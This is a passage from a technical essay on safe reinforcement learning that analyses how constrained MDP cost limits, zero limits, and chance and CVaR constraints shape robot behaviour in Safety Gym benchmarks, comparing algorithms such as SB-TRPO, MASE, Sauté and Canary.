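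Separate limits also make training harder. Roy and colleagues warn that the ordinary Lagrangian method can become unstable and inefficient with several constraints, and they had trouble themselves with the five rules in Arena. Limits on rare events are difficult for another reason. If a robot trained for 10,000 episodes, as Point did in 2019, and just met a limit of one injury per 1,000 episodes throughout, it would cause only about ten injuries. Most updates to the multiplier on injuries would be based on episodes with no injuries and would lower it, until the next injury raised it again.

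Researchers have tried using several constraints on harder problems than moving across a cluttered floor. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) presents a method for driving and tests it on public and proprietary data and on its transfer to a real fleet of autonomous vehicles. Combined with existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the method could match the baselines' reward with significantly fewer constraint violations. This is encouraging for separate constraints, but the number of violations doesn't measure how serious the remaining ones were.

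### Putting people before shelves

A designer who thinks that no number of scratched shelves could justify an injury will want a strict priority. The designer first keeps only the policies with the fewest expected injuries, then narrows these to the ones with the fewest expected scratches, and maximizes reward among those that remain. This requires solving a series of CMDPs, in which the lowest cost found at each stage becomes a limit at the next.

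As a result, the warehouse robot stands still. Driving along the shelves and idling both cause no injuries, but idling also causes no grazes, so the number of goals reached never affects the choice. To work, the method needs a threshold for the lesser harm, as in the thresholded lexicographic methods that Pihlakas describes. If the designer asks for as few injuries as possible, then at most 25 grazes, and then as many goals as possible, the robot drives along the shelves in every episode.

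The order of priority matters only when no policy can meet all the thresholds. In that case, separate limits don't determine whether the robot should scrape more shelves or endanger more people.

A Lagrangian algorithm would still produce some behaviour in that case, but its trade-off between the harms would be poorly justified. If the robot is 10 grazes and 0.2 injuries over its limits, and both multipliers have the same step size, the multiplier on grazes rises fifty times as fast. The designer can correct this by rescaling the costs or the step sizes, but that brings back the problem of choosing weights.

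### Measuring how bad a harm is

Weights are easiest to defend when the harm has a physical unit. PowerZooJax's *reward cost split*, part of the documentation for a set of power-grid tasks, describes environments where the reward covers economic goals, such as cheap generation or trading profit, and the costs cover violations of physical limits. Each kind of violation has its own limit. The cost of an overloaded line is measured in megawatts, so an overload of ten megawatts counts ten times as much as an overload of one. The scale is still a choice, since one step at ten megawatts counts the same as ten steps at one megawatt, though equipment may not fail that way. CRAX's depth-dependent hazards, in the 2026 benchmark, use distance in a similar way.

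Many harms have no such unit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, try to learn a cost function from people, who compare pairs of recorded runs and also label each run safe or unsafe. The usual way to turn comparisons into costs is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers run A to run B is

1 / (1 + e^(C(A) − C(B)))

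where C is the estimated cost of a run. The greater the difference in cost, the more certain the preference.

Comparisons like these reveal the order of harms better than their size. If 99% of people prefer a run with a graze to a run with an injury, and 99% also prefer the graze to a fatal accident, the model places both the injury and the fatal accident about 4.6 units above the graze. A cost limit applies to an average, so it depends on the sizes of the harms as well as the order, which is all a ranking needs.

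Li and colleagues argue that the true costs of runs are heavy-tailed. A few runs have very high totals because one accident tends to lead to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger again soon. The Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric spread of costs, so it can underestimate the average and make an unsafe policy appear to meet the cost limit.

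Their remedy is a margin, which they call a dead zone. Ordinary training pushes the estimated cost of every run that people labelled unsafe above the estimated limit, which is zero. With the dead zone, training pushes it above some positive number δ instead. They also add a term that favours more widely spread estimates, to give the agent a clearer signal. They prove that the dead zone raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs at every stage of training. They report that their method matches the true safety requirements better than earlier methods and achieves better safety and reward on standard benchmarks.

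The proof shows that the estimates move up, but not that they stop at the right values. The dead zone uses the same δ for every unsafe run, so it mainly separates unsafe runs from safe ones. The gap between the estimates for a fatal accident and a broken finger still depends on the comparisons.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, assume that nobody can write down the true definition of safety. They use sparser information, labels on whole runs, to estimate how much each step affected safety. The estimates can differ from step to step even if people only said whether each run was safe. But if a graze and an injury get the same "unsafe" label, the label doesn't show which is worse.

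### The case for indicators

Because weights are hard to choose, there is a good argument for leaving them out. Roy and colleagues restrict their method to indicator costs because this makes a task easier to specify. A designer only has to decide which events count. The limit is then a frequency, which anyone can check by counting. A limit of 25 on a weighted cost is more ambiguous, since it could mean many grazes or a few injuries. Bad weights can also mislead, such as those that Safety Gym applies when a researcher turns off its indicator.

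Indicators can also express severity if a designer uses several for the same harm. For example, a designer could let the simulated ant exceed its threshold of 2.62 in at most 25 steps per episode and exceed 3.9 in at most one. Both limits are still frequencies, but the second discourages an ant that is already speeding from exceeding 3.9. The same approach works for a hazard, with one limit on steps anywhere inside the circle and a stricter one on steps within ten centimetres of the centre.

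A designer can count a long scrape along a pillar as one collision by setting the cost indicator to 1 only in the step when contact begins. The state then has to record whether the robot was already touching the pillar, which is a small case of state augmentation. A second indicator for contact above a certain force could count hard collisions separately. With current Lagrangian methods, each new indicator with its own limit adds another multiplier to adjust, so a designer would probably be limited to a few grades of harm.

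## What does a cost limit above zero permit?

A cost limit of 25 in a 1,000-step episode allows the robot to do something unsafe 2.5% of the time. At that rate, a machine working an eight-hour shift would spend 12 minutes in a hazard or touching something it should avoid.

The total permitted over training is much larger. Ray and colleagues note that the average training episode meets the limit if the cost rate multiplied by the episode length is at most d. With d = 25 and 1,000 steps per episode, the cost rate can be as high as 0.025. In 2019, each Point or Car run lasted 10 million steps, so a run that just met the limit on average would include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo runs lasted 100 million steps, which would allow 2.5 million unsafe ones. Unsafe steps do no harm in a simulator, but this many would destroy most real robots.

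### Choosing the number

Safety Gym lets the designer choose the limit. Its own experiments and SafePO use 25, but other papers use different values. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero and also test some algorithms at 15. Li and colleagues, who learn costs from people's comparisons, use 5 for simulated bodies that run, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They use 0.1 for two driving tasks from another simulator. A robot that averages 30 unsafe steps per episode in Push is therefore safe under Li and colleagues' limit but not under SafePO's.

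### What a limit of 25 demands

The same cost limit requires much larger reductions in cost in some tasks than in others. Ji and colleagues report the cost of plain PPO, which has no safety constraint, as a multiple of the limit. PPO's cost is 1.93 times the limit when the Point robot does the Goal task at level 1, and 16.09 times the limit when the Car robot does the Button task. Meeting the limit means cutting PPO's cost by about 48% in the first case and 94% in the second.

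The table converts these multiples into unsafe steps. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms, and the last column gives the highest return among those that met the limit, as a share of PPO's return.

| Task (all at level 1) | PPO's unsafe steps per episode | Cut needed to reach 25 | Best return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, Doggo | 33 | 24% | 53% |
| Goal, Point | 48 | 48% | 72% |
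| Button, Car | 402 | 94% | 1% |
| Circle, Doggo | 829 | 97% | 77% |
| Velocity, humanoid | 961 | 97% | 73% |

A large cut in cost is sometimes easy to make. The humanoid speeds almost all the time under PPO, but it can meet the cost limit by slowing down and still earn most of the reward. Cutting cost is harder for Car in Button, where it has to find its way between hazards, wrong buttons and moving gremlins. Only two of the eight algorithms met the limit there. One earned 1% of PPO's return, and the other had a negative return, which is possible because the dense reward penalizes moving away from the target.

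These figures depend on how well each algorithm learned. On the Push task with the Car robot, one constrained algorithm stays within the limit and gets a 38% higher return than PPO. A constraint cannot raise the best possible return, so PPO must have failed to find better policies. The 1% in Button may likewise be due more to weak algorithms than to an impossible task.

### A uniform limit of 20

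Li and colleagues say they scale their limits with task difficulty to keep the comparison between algorithms informative. They argue that a single limit for every task would be meaningless in the easy tasks if it were loose and would make the hard tasks infeasible if it were tight. They tested this by retraining every method with a limit of 20. The table shows the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs. Goal is missing because its limit was already 20.

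| Task | Task-specific limit | Return at that limit | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Li and colleagues say that returns on Push and Button fell to near zero. That slightly overstates the drop for PPO-Lagrangian, which kept 38% of its earlier return on Push and 29% on Button, but returns fell steeply for every method that had been doing well.

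They also say that the uniform limit made the methods' capabilities indistinguishable. This is roughly true of returns on Push, where three of the four methods scored between 1.77 and 1.90, but the safe methods could still be identified by their costs. The method that learned its costs from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model averaged 28 unsafe steps on Push, well over the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian and Li and colleagues' own method stayed close to 20.

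In the three running tasks, agents under the higher limit exceeded their speed thresholds about four times as often, as the limit allowed, but their return rose by at most 7%. The Walker2d agent went from about 5 speeding steps per episode to about 20, and its return rose by 18 points, much less than the spread of 142 between its training runs.

Tuning the limit to the task is sensible if the aim is to compare algorithms, because a limit that all or none of them can meet doesn't show which is better. But a limit chosen this way depends on what current algorithms can achieve rather than on how much harm is acceptable. The hazards in Goal and Button are the same circles on the floor, and a step inside one does equal damage in both tasks, but Li and colleagues allow twice as many unsafe steps in Button because it is harder.

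This does not fit well with Ray and colleagues' view that the limit marks the point where safety saturates. If that point is 20 unsafe steps in Goal, the next 20 would have to be harmless in Button, and a task's difficulty does not make unsafe steps harmless.

### What a limit of zero means

With a limit of zero, the constraint forbids harm instead of rationing it. Suppose costs are never negative. The costs in an episode can then add up to zero only if each of them is zero, and the average over all possible episodes can be zero only if episodes with any cost have no probability. So

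J_c(π) = 0 is equivalent to P(c_t > 0 for some step t) = 0

This is an almost-sure constraint, which means the probability that the agent ever does anything unsafe is zero. Technically, an event with probability zero can still be possible. For example, a random number between 0 and 1 could be exactly 0.5, but the probability of that is zero.

Several difficulties with positive limits disappear when the limit is zero. Discounting doesn't change which policies are feasible, because a collision after 862 safe steps still has a tiny positive weight. The units of cost don't matter, and a robot can't make up for a bad episode by standing idle in others.

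At a limit of zero, the relative weights of harms also stop mattering, which is a drawback. A graze breaks the constraint just as an injury does, so a designer who wants to forbid only injuries has to give them their own cost and limit. The equivalence also fails if costs can be negative, as Ji and colleagues' definition allows.

### The argument for zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that the field has mostly studied the wrong problem for safety-critical uses. They accept a positive limit for soft constraints, such as wear on a machine or a robot's use of its battery, where a low cost is acceptable. But if any positive cost stands for a catastrophe, as with a robot that works near people, they say there is no meaningful acceptable amount of it.

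Their second objection is that a positive limit confuses the statement of the problem with the tuning of the algorithm. They report that, to make progress, an agent needs a violation level of about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 when Point does Push, and well below 1 in the Velocity and Circle tasks. This level also varies with the algorithm and the neural network.

Li and colleagues start from much the same observation and adjust the limit to each task. Wagner and colleagues conclude that a number that varies this much shouldn't be part of the definition of safety. If the purpose is to define a safe robot, Wagner and colleagues have the better argument, because changing the neural network doesn't change how much a collision hurts.

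### Why existing algorithms struggle at zero

When the cost limit is zero, a Lagrangian method can raise its multiplier λ but never lower it, because cost can't fall below the limit. If λ starts too low, the agent may remain unsafe for a long time. If λ becomes too high, it can't come back down, and the agent may learn to do very little.

CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update, searches each time for the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit and differ only slightly from the current policy. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward.

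Wagner and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a small example. In robot terms, suppose an agent can enter a room or stay outside, and entering earns a reward. Once inside, it chooses between a safe action and an unsafe one. The best policy is to always enter and act safely, which incurs no cost. An untrained agent might enter half the time and, once inside, choose the unsafe action half the time.

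Cost falls fastest if the agent enters less often and acts unsafely less often, so CPO makes it do both. CPO's measure of the difference between policies becomes infinite if the new policy rules out an action that the old one sometimes took, so the probability of the unsafe action can shrink but never reach zero. The expected cost therefore stays above the limit, and the recovery never ends. The probability of entering never rises, so the agent can never earn more than half of the best possible return.

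With a positive limit, this agent's cost would fall below the limit after enough recovery steps. CPO would then resume maximizing reward by making the agent enter more often and act unsafely less often.

### How SB-TRPO works

Wagner and colleagues propose an alternative, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), which also allows only small changes to the policy at each update. It calculates the largest reduction in cost that such a change could achieve and requires only a fraction β of that reduction. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it chooses the one with the highest return.

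Suppose the expected cost is 40 and the best small change would bring it down to 32. With β = 0.75, the value in the main experiments, the next policy has to reduce the cost by 6, to 34. The agent can use the rest of the permitted change to earn more reward. In the room example, it can concentrate on avoiding the unsafe action and doesn't have to stop entering the room. With β = 1, the method requires the full reduction and behaves like CPO.

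SB-TRPO doesn't need a separate recovery phase because the cost reduction it requires shrinks as the cost does. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and exact updates, the cost converges to its lowest possible value for any β above 0. If β is also below 1, the return converges to the highest possible among policies with that cost. So when a zero-cost policy exists, the agent approaches the one with the highest return.

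A neural network can't carry out these updates exactly, so the practical version calculates one step that would raise reward the most and another that would lower cost the most, then mixes them. The cost step gets only as much weight as it needs to reach the required reduction. If the mixed step is small enough and the estimates are exact, it lowers the cost, and it doesn't lower the reward unless the two aims conflict directly.

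Measurements during training support this account of CPO's weakness. When the Car robot does the Circle task, CPO's updates are mostly at right angles to the direction that would increase reward, or point away from it. SB-TRPO's updates are mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to that direction, so they make some progress on the task.

### Results at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten algorithms from SafePO, all with a limit of zero, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The navigation tasks were at level 2, the most crowded level. Each agent trained for 20 million steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

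Average cost is a poor measure of success when any violation counts as failure, so they used two others. The safety probability is the share of episodes without an unsafe step. The safe return is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table gives both for five of the tasks.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, Car | 99%, 7.5 | 86%, 7.5 | 81%, 11 | 99%, 0.96 |
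| Goal, Point | 68%, 1.6 | 47%, 1.3 | 79%, 0.09 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Push, Car | 71%, 0.38 | 65%, −0.13 | 89%, −0.19 | 93%, −1.3 |
| Velocity, hopper | 100%, 860 | 58%, 510 | 60%, 72 | 100%, 880 |
| Velocity, swimmer | 98%, 48 | 57%, 18 | 33%, 1.3 | 99%, −3.8 |

CPO is usually the safest of these four, but in most tasks it achieves little or nothing. Videos of Car in the Goal task show CPO keeping away from the part of the floor where the goals and hazards are, while SB-TRPO steers slowly around the obstacles. With the hopper, though, CPO does at least as well as SB-TRPO.

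SB-TRPO is the best compromise in most of these tasks. With the swimmer, however, the P3O algorithm earned an average return of 110 at an average cost of 0.22, against 49 and 0.87 for SB-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that P3O was the most effective swimmer, with the fewest unsafe behaviours.

No algorithm came close to perfect safety in the harder navigation tasks. In the Goal task with the Point robot, SB-TRPO broke the constraint in about a third of episodes. Its average cost was 18, so the agent would count as safe under the usual limit of 25.

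Wagner and colleagues attribute much of the remaining harm to sparse and noisy information. A robot receives a cost only when it touches something, so it learns little from near misses. Randomness in the policies probably also contributes. SafePO's policies add random noise of the same size to the motor commands in every state, and near a hazard an unlucky run of noise can push the robot into it.

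### What agents do with an allowance of 15

Wagner and colleagues trained four of the older algorithms again with a limit of 15 to see what a positive limit changes. The effect was clearest for the swimmer. With CPO, the share of episodes without any speeding fell from 99% to 0.1%. The agent could stay under the speed threshold almost all the time, but it no longer did so because the limit allowed some speeding.

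They conclude that in the easier tasks the extra allowance made agents much less safe without substantially improving reward. Their results for Circle only partly support this. CPO's safety probability there fell from 99% to 54%, but its safe return rose from 0.96 to 8.3. C-TRPO's safety probability fell from 97% to 69%, and its safe return rose from 0.54 to 11. Both algorithms had been stuck near the middle of the circle, and the allowance let them learn the task. A positive limit can therefore help training even when the designer wants no violations in the end.

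SB-TRPO has no cost limit to tune, but it does have a parameter, β. In theory, any β between 0 and 1 leads to the same final cost and return. In the experiments, values from 0.6 to 0.9 traded reward against safety almost linearly. With β still at 0.75, changing how the algorithm estimates the value of actions reduced Point's safety probability in Goal from 68% to 51% and raised its safe return from 1.6 to 5.0. Wagner and colleagues have improved the definition of safety by removing the tuned number from it, but how safe the trained agent is still depends on β.

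### Tolerable rates and forbidden harms

Many engineering standards state tolerable rates of harm. In aircraft certification, for example, engineers work with a target of roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They use a number because no aircraft is perfectly reliable and a target of zero would give them no way to decide which of two imperfect designs is good enough, not because they think a crash is acceptable at that rate. A limit of zero in a CMDP has the same drawback, since it rules out a robot that hits someone once in a million episodes as well as one that hits someone every day.

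A limit of zero may also be impossible to meet when the cost depends on people the robot doesn't control. A designer can reasonably forbid a robot to exceed a speed threshold, because the robot controls its own speed. But if someone can always step into its path, every policy that moves the robot has some chance of a collision, and perhaps even standing still does. The designer then has to define the cost more narrowly, for instance by counting only collisions above a certain speed, or accept a small positive rate of collisions.

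But the aircraft target differs from d = 25 in purpose as well as size, because engineers are trying to prevent the accidents it limits. An agent that maximizes reward treats its limit as an allowance, and deliberately exceeds the speed threshold if that increases its reward. Even a very low limit on injuries would let an agent occasionally take a shortcut through a crowd. This is the best reason to set a limit of zero on serious harms that the agent can avoid, while a positive limit is adequate for minor damage such as scraped shelves and worn tyres.

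When an agent can't rule out a harm, a limit far below 1 comes much closer to prohibiting it than a limit of 25 does. With indicator costs, any episode with a violation costs at least 1, so an expected total of 0.01 means at most 1% of episodes contain one. Under a limit of 25, every episode could include a violation.

Testing can't establish that a policy's violation rate is zero. Wagner and colleagues average their results over the last 50 episodes of training. A policy with a 6% chance of a violation in each episode would still complete 50 episodes without one about 5% of the time. Longer tests can support claims of lower rates, but only a proof or a separate safeguard, such as a governor that physically limits a robot's speed, can rule a harm out. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding such safeguards when deploying SB-TRPO.

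## What can happen in single episodes when only the average is limited?

Two robots can have the same expected cost and very different episodes. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit on expected cost is 25. One robot clips the edge of a hazard for exactly 25 steps in every episode. The other does nothing unsafe in 97.5% of episodes but is stuck in a hazard for all 1,000 steps in the remaining 2.5%. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both are feasible, and they rank equally if they reach the same number of goals.

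Over the worst 5% of its episodes, the steady robot's average cost is still 25. The erratic robot's is 500, because half of those episodes cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing. No robot that meets the limit of 25 can have a higher average over its worst 5%, because when costs are never negative, that average is at most 20 times the overall average. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use a bound of this kind to argue for limiting the worst episodes directly.

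An average limit of 25 also does little to control how often an episode's cost exceeds 25. A robot with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and no cost in the rest averages 24.96, which is within the limit.

The standard constraint can't distinguish the steady robot from the erratic one because expected cost depends only on the occupancy measure, the share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. Both robots spend 2.5% of their time in hazards, so their expected cost is the same whether the unsafe steps come a few per episode or all at once.

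### Hard layouts

The erratic robot's bad episodes may be caused by particular room layouts rather than chance. Safety Gym rearranges the room for every episode, so the expected cost is also an average over layouts. Suppose that in one layout out of forty, hazards surround the goal and the robot gets stuck every time. Its costs have the same distribution as before, so it still meets the limit on average cost, but it would fail again if it were put back in such a room.

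An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to concentrate its unsafe steps in certain layouts. The multiplier λ penalizes an unsafe step equally in every layout, so the agent takes most of them where they gain it the most reward, which may well be in crowded rooms. Suppose a fifth of the rooms are crowded, and the robot takes 105 unsafe steps in each of those and 5 in each of the others. The average is 25. In a building where half the rooms are crowded, the same policy would average 55. CRAX's definition applies the limit from every starting state, so it would exclude this robot.

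### Limiting the bad episodes

Ray and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that a CMDP can use other kinds of constraint, such as chance constraints, constraints on conditional value at risk, and separate constraints for each state.

Let C be the total cost of an episode. A chance constraint limits how often C exceeds some level ℓ:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

With ℓ = 25 and ε = 0.05, both robots pass, because the erratic one exceeds 25 in only 2.5% of its episodes. With ε = 0.02, the erratic robot fails. In both cases, an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000.

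Another version, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the agent ever does anything unsafe during an episode. A 5% limit reverses the results for the two robots. The erratic one passes, and the steady one fails because it enters a hazard in every episode. That is the right result if the first unsafe step is the one that matters. If a hazard were a pit that destroyed the robot, the steady policy would lose a robot in every episode, and the erratic policy would lose one in every forty episodes.

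Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. A CVaR constraint requires

CVaR_ε(C) ≤ ℓ, where CVaR_ε(C) = min over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / ε

The minimizing η is the cost at which the worst fraction begins. For the erratic robot with ε = 0.05, η is 0 and the formula gives 0 + 25/0.05 = 500. To keep CVaR within a limit of 25, this robot could get stuck in at most one episode in 800, whereas the same limit on the average allows one in 40. CVaR equals the ordinary average when ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε shrinks towards zero.

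An almost-sure constraint, P(C ≤ ℓ) = 1, applies to every episode. With ℓ = 25, the steady robot satisfies it, but the erratic one fails no matter how rarely it gets stuck.

A per-state constraint limits the expected cost of the next action in each state:

E[c(s,a)] ≤ d for every state s, with a chosen by the policy

With indicator costs, d is then the highest probability of an unsafe action that the designer will accept in any situation. Both robots violate this limit for any d below 1, because each is certain to take an unsafe action in some situations.

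| Constraint | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| E[C] ≤ 25 | Met (25) | Met (25) |
| P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | Met (0) | Met (0.025) |
| P(C > 25) ≤ 0.02 | Met (0) | Not met (0.025) |
| P(C > 0) ≤ 0.05 | Not met (1) | Met (0.025) |
| CVaR at 5% ≤ 25 | Met (25) | Not met (500) |
| P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Met (1) | Not met (0.975) |
| E[c(s,a)] ≤ 0.025 in every state | Not met (1) | Not met (1) |

A CMDP can express several of these constraints if the state records how much cost the agent has incurred so far in the episode. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes the standard way to express a chance constraint, which assigns an episode a cost of 1 if its accumulated cost exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this new cost is the probability of exceeding ℓ, and its limit is ε. Setting that limit to zero gives the almost-sure constraint.

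Constraining CVaR takes a little more work. The designer chooses a number η, counts only the unsafe steps after the first η in each episode, and limits the expected count to ε·(ℓ − η). A policy that meets this limit for at least one η also meets the CVaR constraint, but a badly chosen η excludes good policies. The steady robot, for instance, meets the limit only when η = 25.

A constrained Markov decision process can express a limit on bad episodes. Safety Gym's standard tasks, however, assign a cost to each unsafe step separately, and the robot observes its surroundings but not the cost it has already accumulated.

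### Why the agent has to see its spending

Suppose a robot can save time by taking shortcuts through hazards, and each shortcut takes 5 unsafe steps. Some episodes have two shortcuts and others have ten. If no episode may have more than 25 unsafe steps, the robot can take up to five shortcuts per episode.

A robot that can't observe how many shortcuts it has taken can't follow this rule. The sixth shortcut looks the same as the first, so the robot has to take both with the same probability. Any probability above zero leaves some chance of six shortcuts in one episode, so the robot can only meet the constraint by never taking any. A robot that knows how many it has taken can take the first five and drive around the rest.

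Under the standard constraint, the agent gains nothing from remembering what happened earlier in an episode, because every policy with memory can be matched by a memoryless policy with the same expected return and cost. However, the memoryless policy may distribute its costs across episodes quite differently.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". The budget b starts at the cost limit and changes at every step:

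b₀ = d, b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t) / γ

With γ = 1 this is ordinary subtraction. The reward also changes, so that the agent earns its usual reward while it is within the budget and receives a large penalty at each step once it has exceeded it. The result is an MDP with no constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Because the budget is an input, one trained policy can also work with different limits.

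If γ is below 1, dividing the unspent budget by γ makes it grow, because later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, the robot could therefore be safe for 138 steps and then stay in a hazard for the remaining 862 in every episode, and still satisfy an almost-sure limit of 25 on discounted cost.

Training can also fail. The penalty must be finite, so an agent may risk exceeding the budget if the reward is high enough. Once it has done so, it can't restore the budget, and further unsafe steps bring no additional penalty.

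In CRAX's experiments, PPO-Lagrangian, which limits only the average cost, kept that average below 25 in 23 of 24 tasks, counting each difficulty level separately. PPO with Sauté, which uses a stricter definition of safety, did so in only 6. Tomilin and colleagues report that the Sauté agents met the limit in the tasks with a robot arm and with hazards along a path, but otherwise behaved much like plain PPO.

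### How the formulations relate

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint, not including CVaR. Much of their comparison rests on the remaining budget. If costs are never negative, the total stays within the limit exactly when

c_t ≤ b_t at every step t

This turns a limit on the whole episode into a limit on each step, with a threshold that changes as the agent accumulates cost. An almost-sure constraint on each step can therefore replace an almost-sure limit on the total. The same kind of constraint also covers an ordinary speed limit, where the threshold is the same at every step.

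The survey similarly claims that a limit on expected total cost is a special case of limits on the expected cost at each step. This is true only in a weak sense, because the thresholds in the proof depend on the policy. Suppose an episode has two steps and the expected total cost may not exceed 1. One feasible policy incurs a cost of 1 at the first step, and another incurs a cost of 1 at the second. Fixed thresholds that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at both steps, for a total of 2. The almost-sure version avoids this problem because the agent can work out the current threshold from the cost it has already incurred.

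Limiting the average cost at each step doesn't rule out the erratic robot either. At any given step, it is in a hazard in 2.5% of episodes, so it meets a limit of 0.025 at every step. A steady robot that crossed the hazard at the same step in every episode would exceed the limit at that step.

The survey replaces the joint chance constraint with a very low cost limit, such as 0.05 expected unsafe steps per episode to keep the probability at or below 5%. This can be far stricter than necessary. The erratic robot is unsafe in only 2.5% of its episodes, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is 25, a thousand times that probability. Wachi and colleagues note that joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, and that most earlier work relies on such approximations or on extra assumptions, such as knowing how the system moves.

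They also state the general price of almost-sure constraints. Agents usually reach a higher level of safety and earn less reward.

### Keeping every training episode within the limit

A year before the survey, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduced MASE, an algorithm built around the moving threshold. The paper calls the general problem generalized safe exploration. MASE must respect the threshold at every step, both during and after training.

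MASE estimates the cost of each action along with a margin of error. The agent may choose only actions whose cost would stay within the threshold even at the top of that margin. If it reaches a state where no action qualifies, an emergency stop ends the episode and returns the agent to the start. The action that led to that state receives a penalty, which is larger when the estimates are more certain. An agent that stops because its estimates are too uncertain is therefore penalized less than one that has reached a state with no safe action.

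The emergency stop is very important with Safety Gym's indicator costs, because the threshold permits any action while the budget allows another unsafe step. Once the budget runs out, the next step has to be safe, and a robot in the middle of a hazard may have no safe step to take.

The experiments used the Goal task at level 1 with the Point and Car robots, five runs of each algorithm and a cost limit of 20. Wachi and colleagues recorded the highest cost of an episode as well as the average. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO (an older relative of PPO) repeatedly exceeded the limit, even after they had finished learning. Sauté was much safer but still exceeded the limit in some episodes. MASE kept the cost of every episode at or below 20, even during training. It also learned faster than Sauté but ended with a lower reward than the other algorithms. Wachi and colleagues think the emergency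 stops were sometimes too cautious and kept the robot from exploring.

The guarantee requires valid margins of error and at least one good policy that stays clear of the thresholds by some distance. Even then, it holds only with high probability. Above all, someone or something has to be able to stop the robot at any moment and take it back to the start. One of the paper's motivating examples is a Mars rover, for which a single mistake could be catastrophic, but nobody is there to carry it back. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stops may be too expensive in hazardous places, where an agent would have to learn to return by itself.

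### Learning from rare episodes

Chance and CVaR constraints can be used without an emergency stop, but they require data about rare episodes. If a robot exceeds its limit in 2% of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes contains two violations on average, and 13% of batches contain none.

Tangri and Calliess measure this difficulty by the relative variance of an estimate, which is its variance divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. With N episodes, the relative variance for a chance constraint that counts violations is proportional to 1/(pN), where p is the probability of a violation. For CVaR, it is proportional to 1/(εN). Halving the permitted fraction of bad episodes therefore roughly doubles the number of episodes the agent needs for an equally reliable estimate.

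Their algorithm, Canary, uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost instead, which it can estimate from all the episodes. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the highest possible chance of a large total for any given mean and variance. To keep that chance at or below ε, Canary requires

(1/ε − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ

Any policy that meets this condition also meets the CVaR constraint, and any policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint. Neither implication holds in reverse. With ε = 0.05, the erratic robot meets the chance constraint if ℓ is at least 0, the CVaR constraint if ℓ is at least 500, and the Cantelli condition only if ℓ is at least about 706.

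Estimating the variance requires state augmentation again. The square of the total cost is a sum over steps, in which each step adds

c_t² + 2·y_t·c_t

where y_t is the cost so far, without discounting. The first unsafe step in an episode adds 1 to the sum, the second adds 3, the third adds 5, and the thousandth adds 1,999. An episode in which the robot gets stuck therefore weighs far more than the same number of unsafe steps spread over many episodes.

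Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks, with 30 runs of each method, and aimed for at most 2% of episodes to go over the limit. The table shows results averaged over the second half of training for their version of Point's Goal task at level 1, where ℓ was 100.

| Method | What it limits | Episodes over 100 | Runs that met the 2% target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
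| CPO | Share of episodes over ℓ | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PPO with CVaR | CVaR | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| CPO with CVaR | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Canary | Cantelli condition | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

All the constrained methods lost more than 80% of PPO's return, and Canary lost 94%. CPO with CVaR met the constraint in as many runs as Canary on this task and had a higher average return, although Tangri and Calliess describe Canary as the only method that reliably met the constraint in every task. Canary's advantage was clearer in a task where a simulated ant has a limited battery. It met the target in all 30 runs, while no other method met it in more than 3% of runs. Canary's return there was 81, compared with 1,321 for PPO.

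Canary's ants exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of episodes, a tenth of the rate the designer allowed. Tangri and Calliess attribute this caution to the Cantelli condition, which must hold even for the worst distribution with a given mean and variance. A less cautious method might assume that the costs follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, these ants would exceed the limit in about one in a billion episodes, roughly two million times less often than they did.

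The method also works best when most episodes have some cost. The erratic robot has no cost in 97.5% of its episodes, so the variance of its cost is almost as hard to estimate as the probability that it gets stuck.

### A multiplier based on the worst episodes

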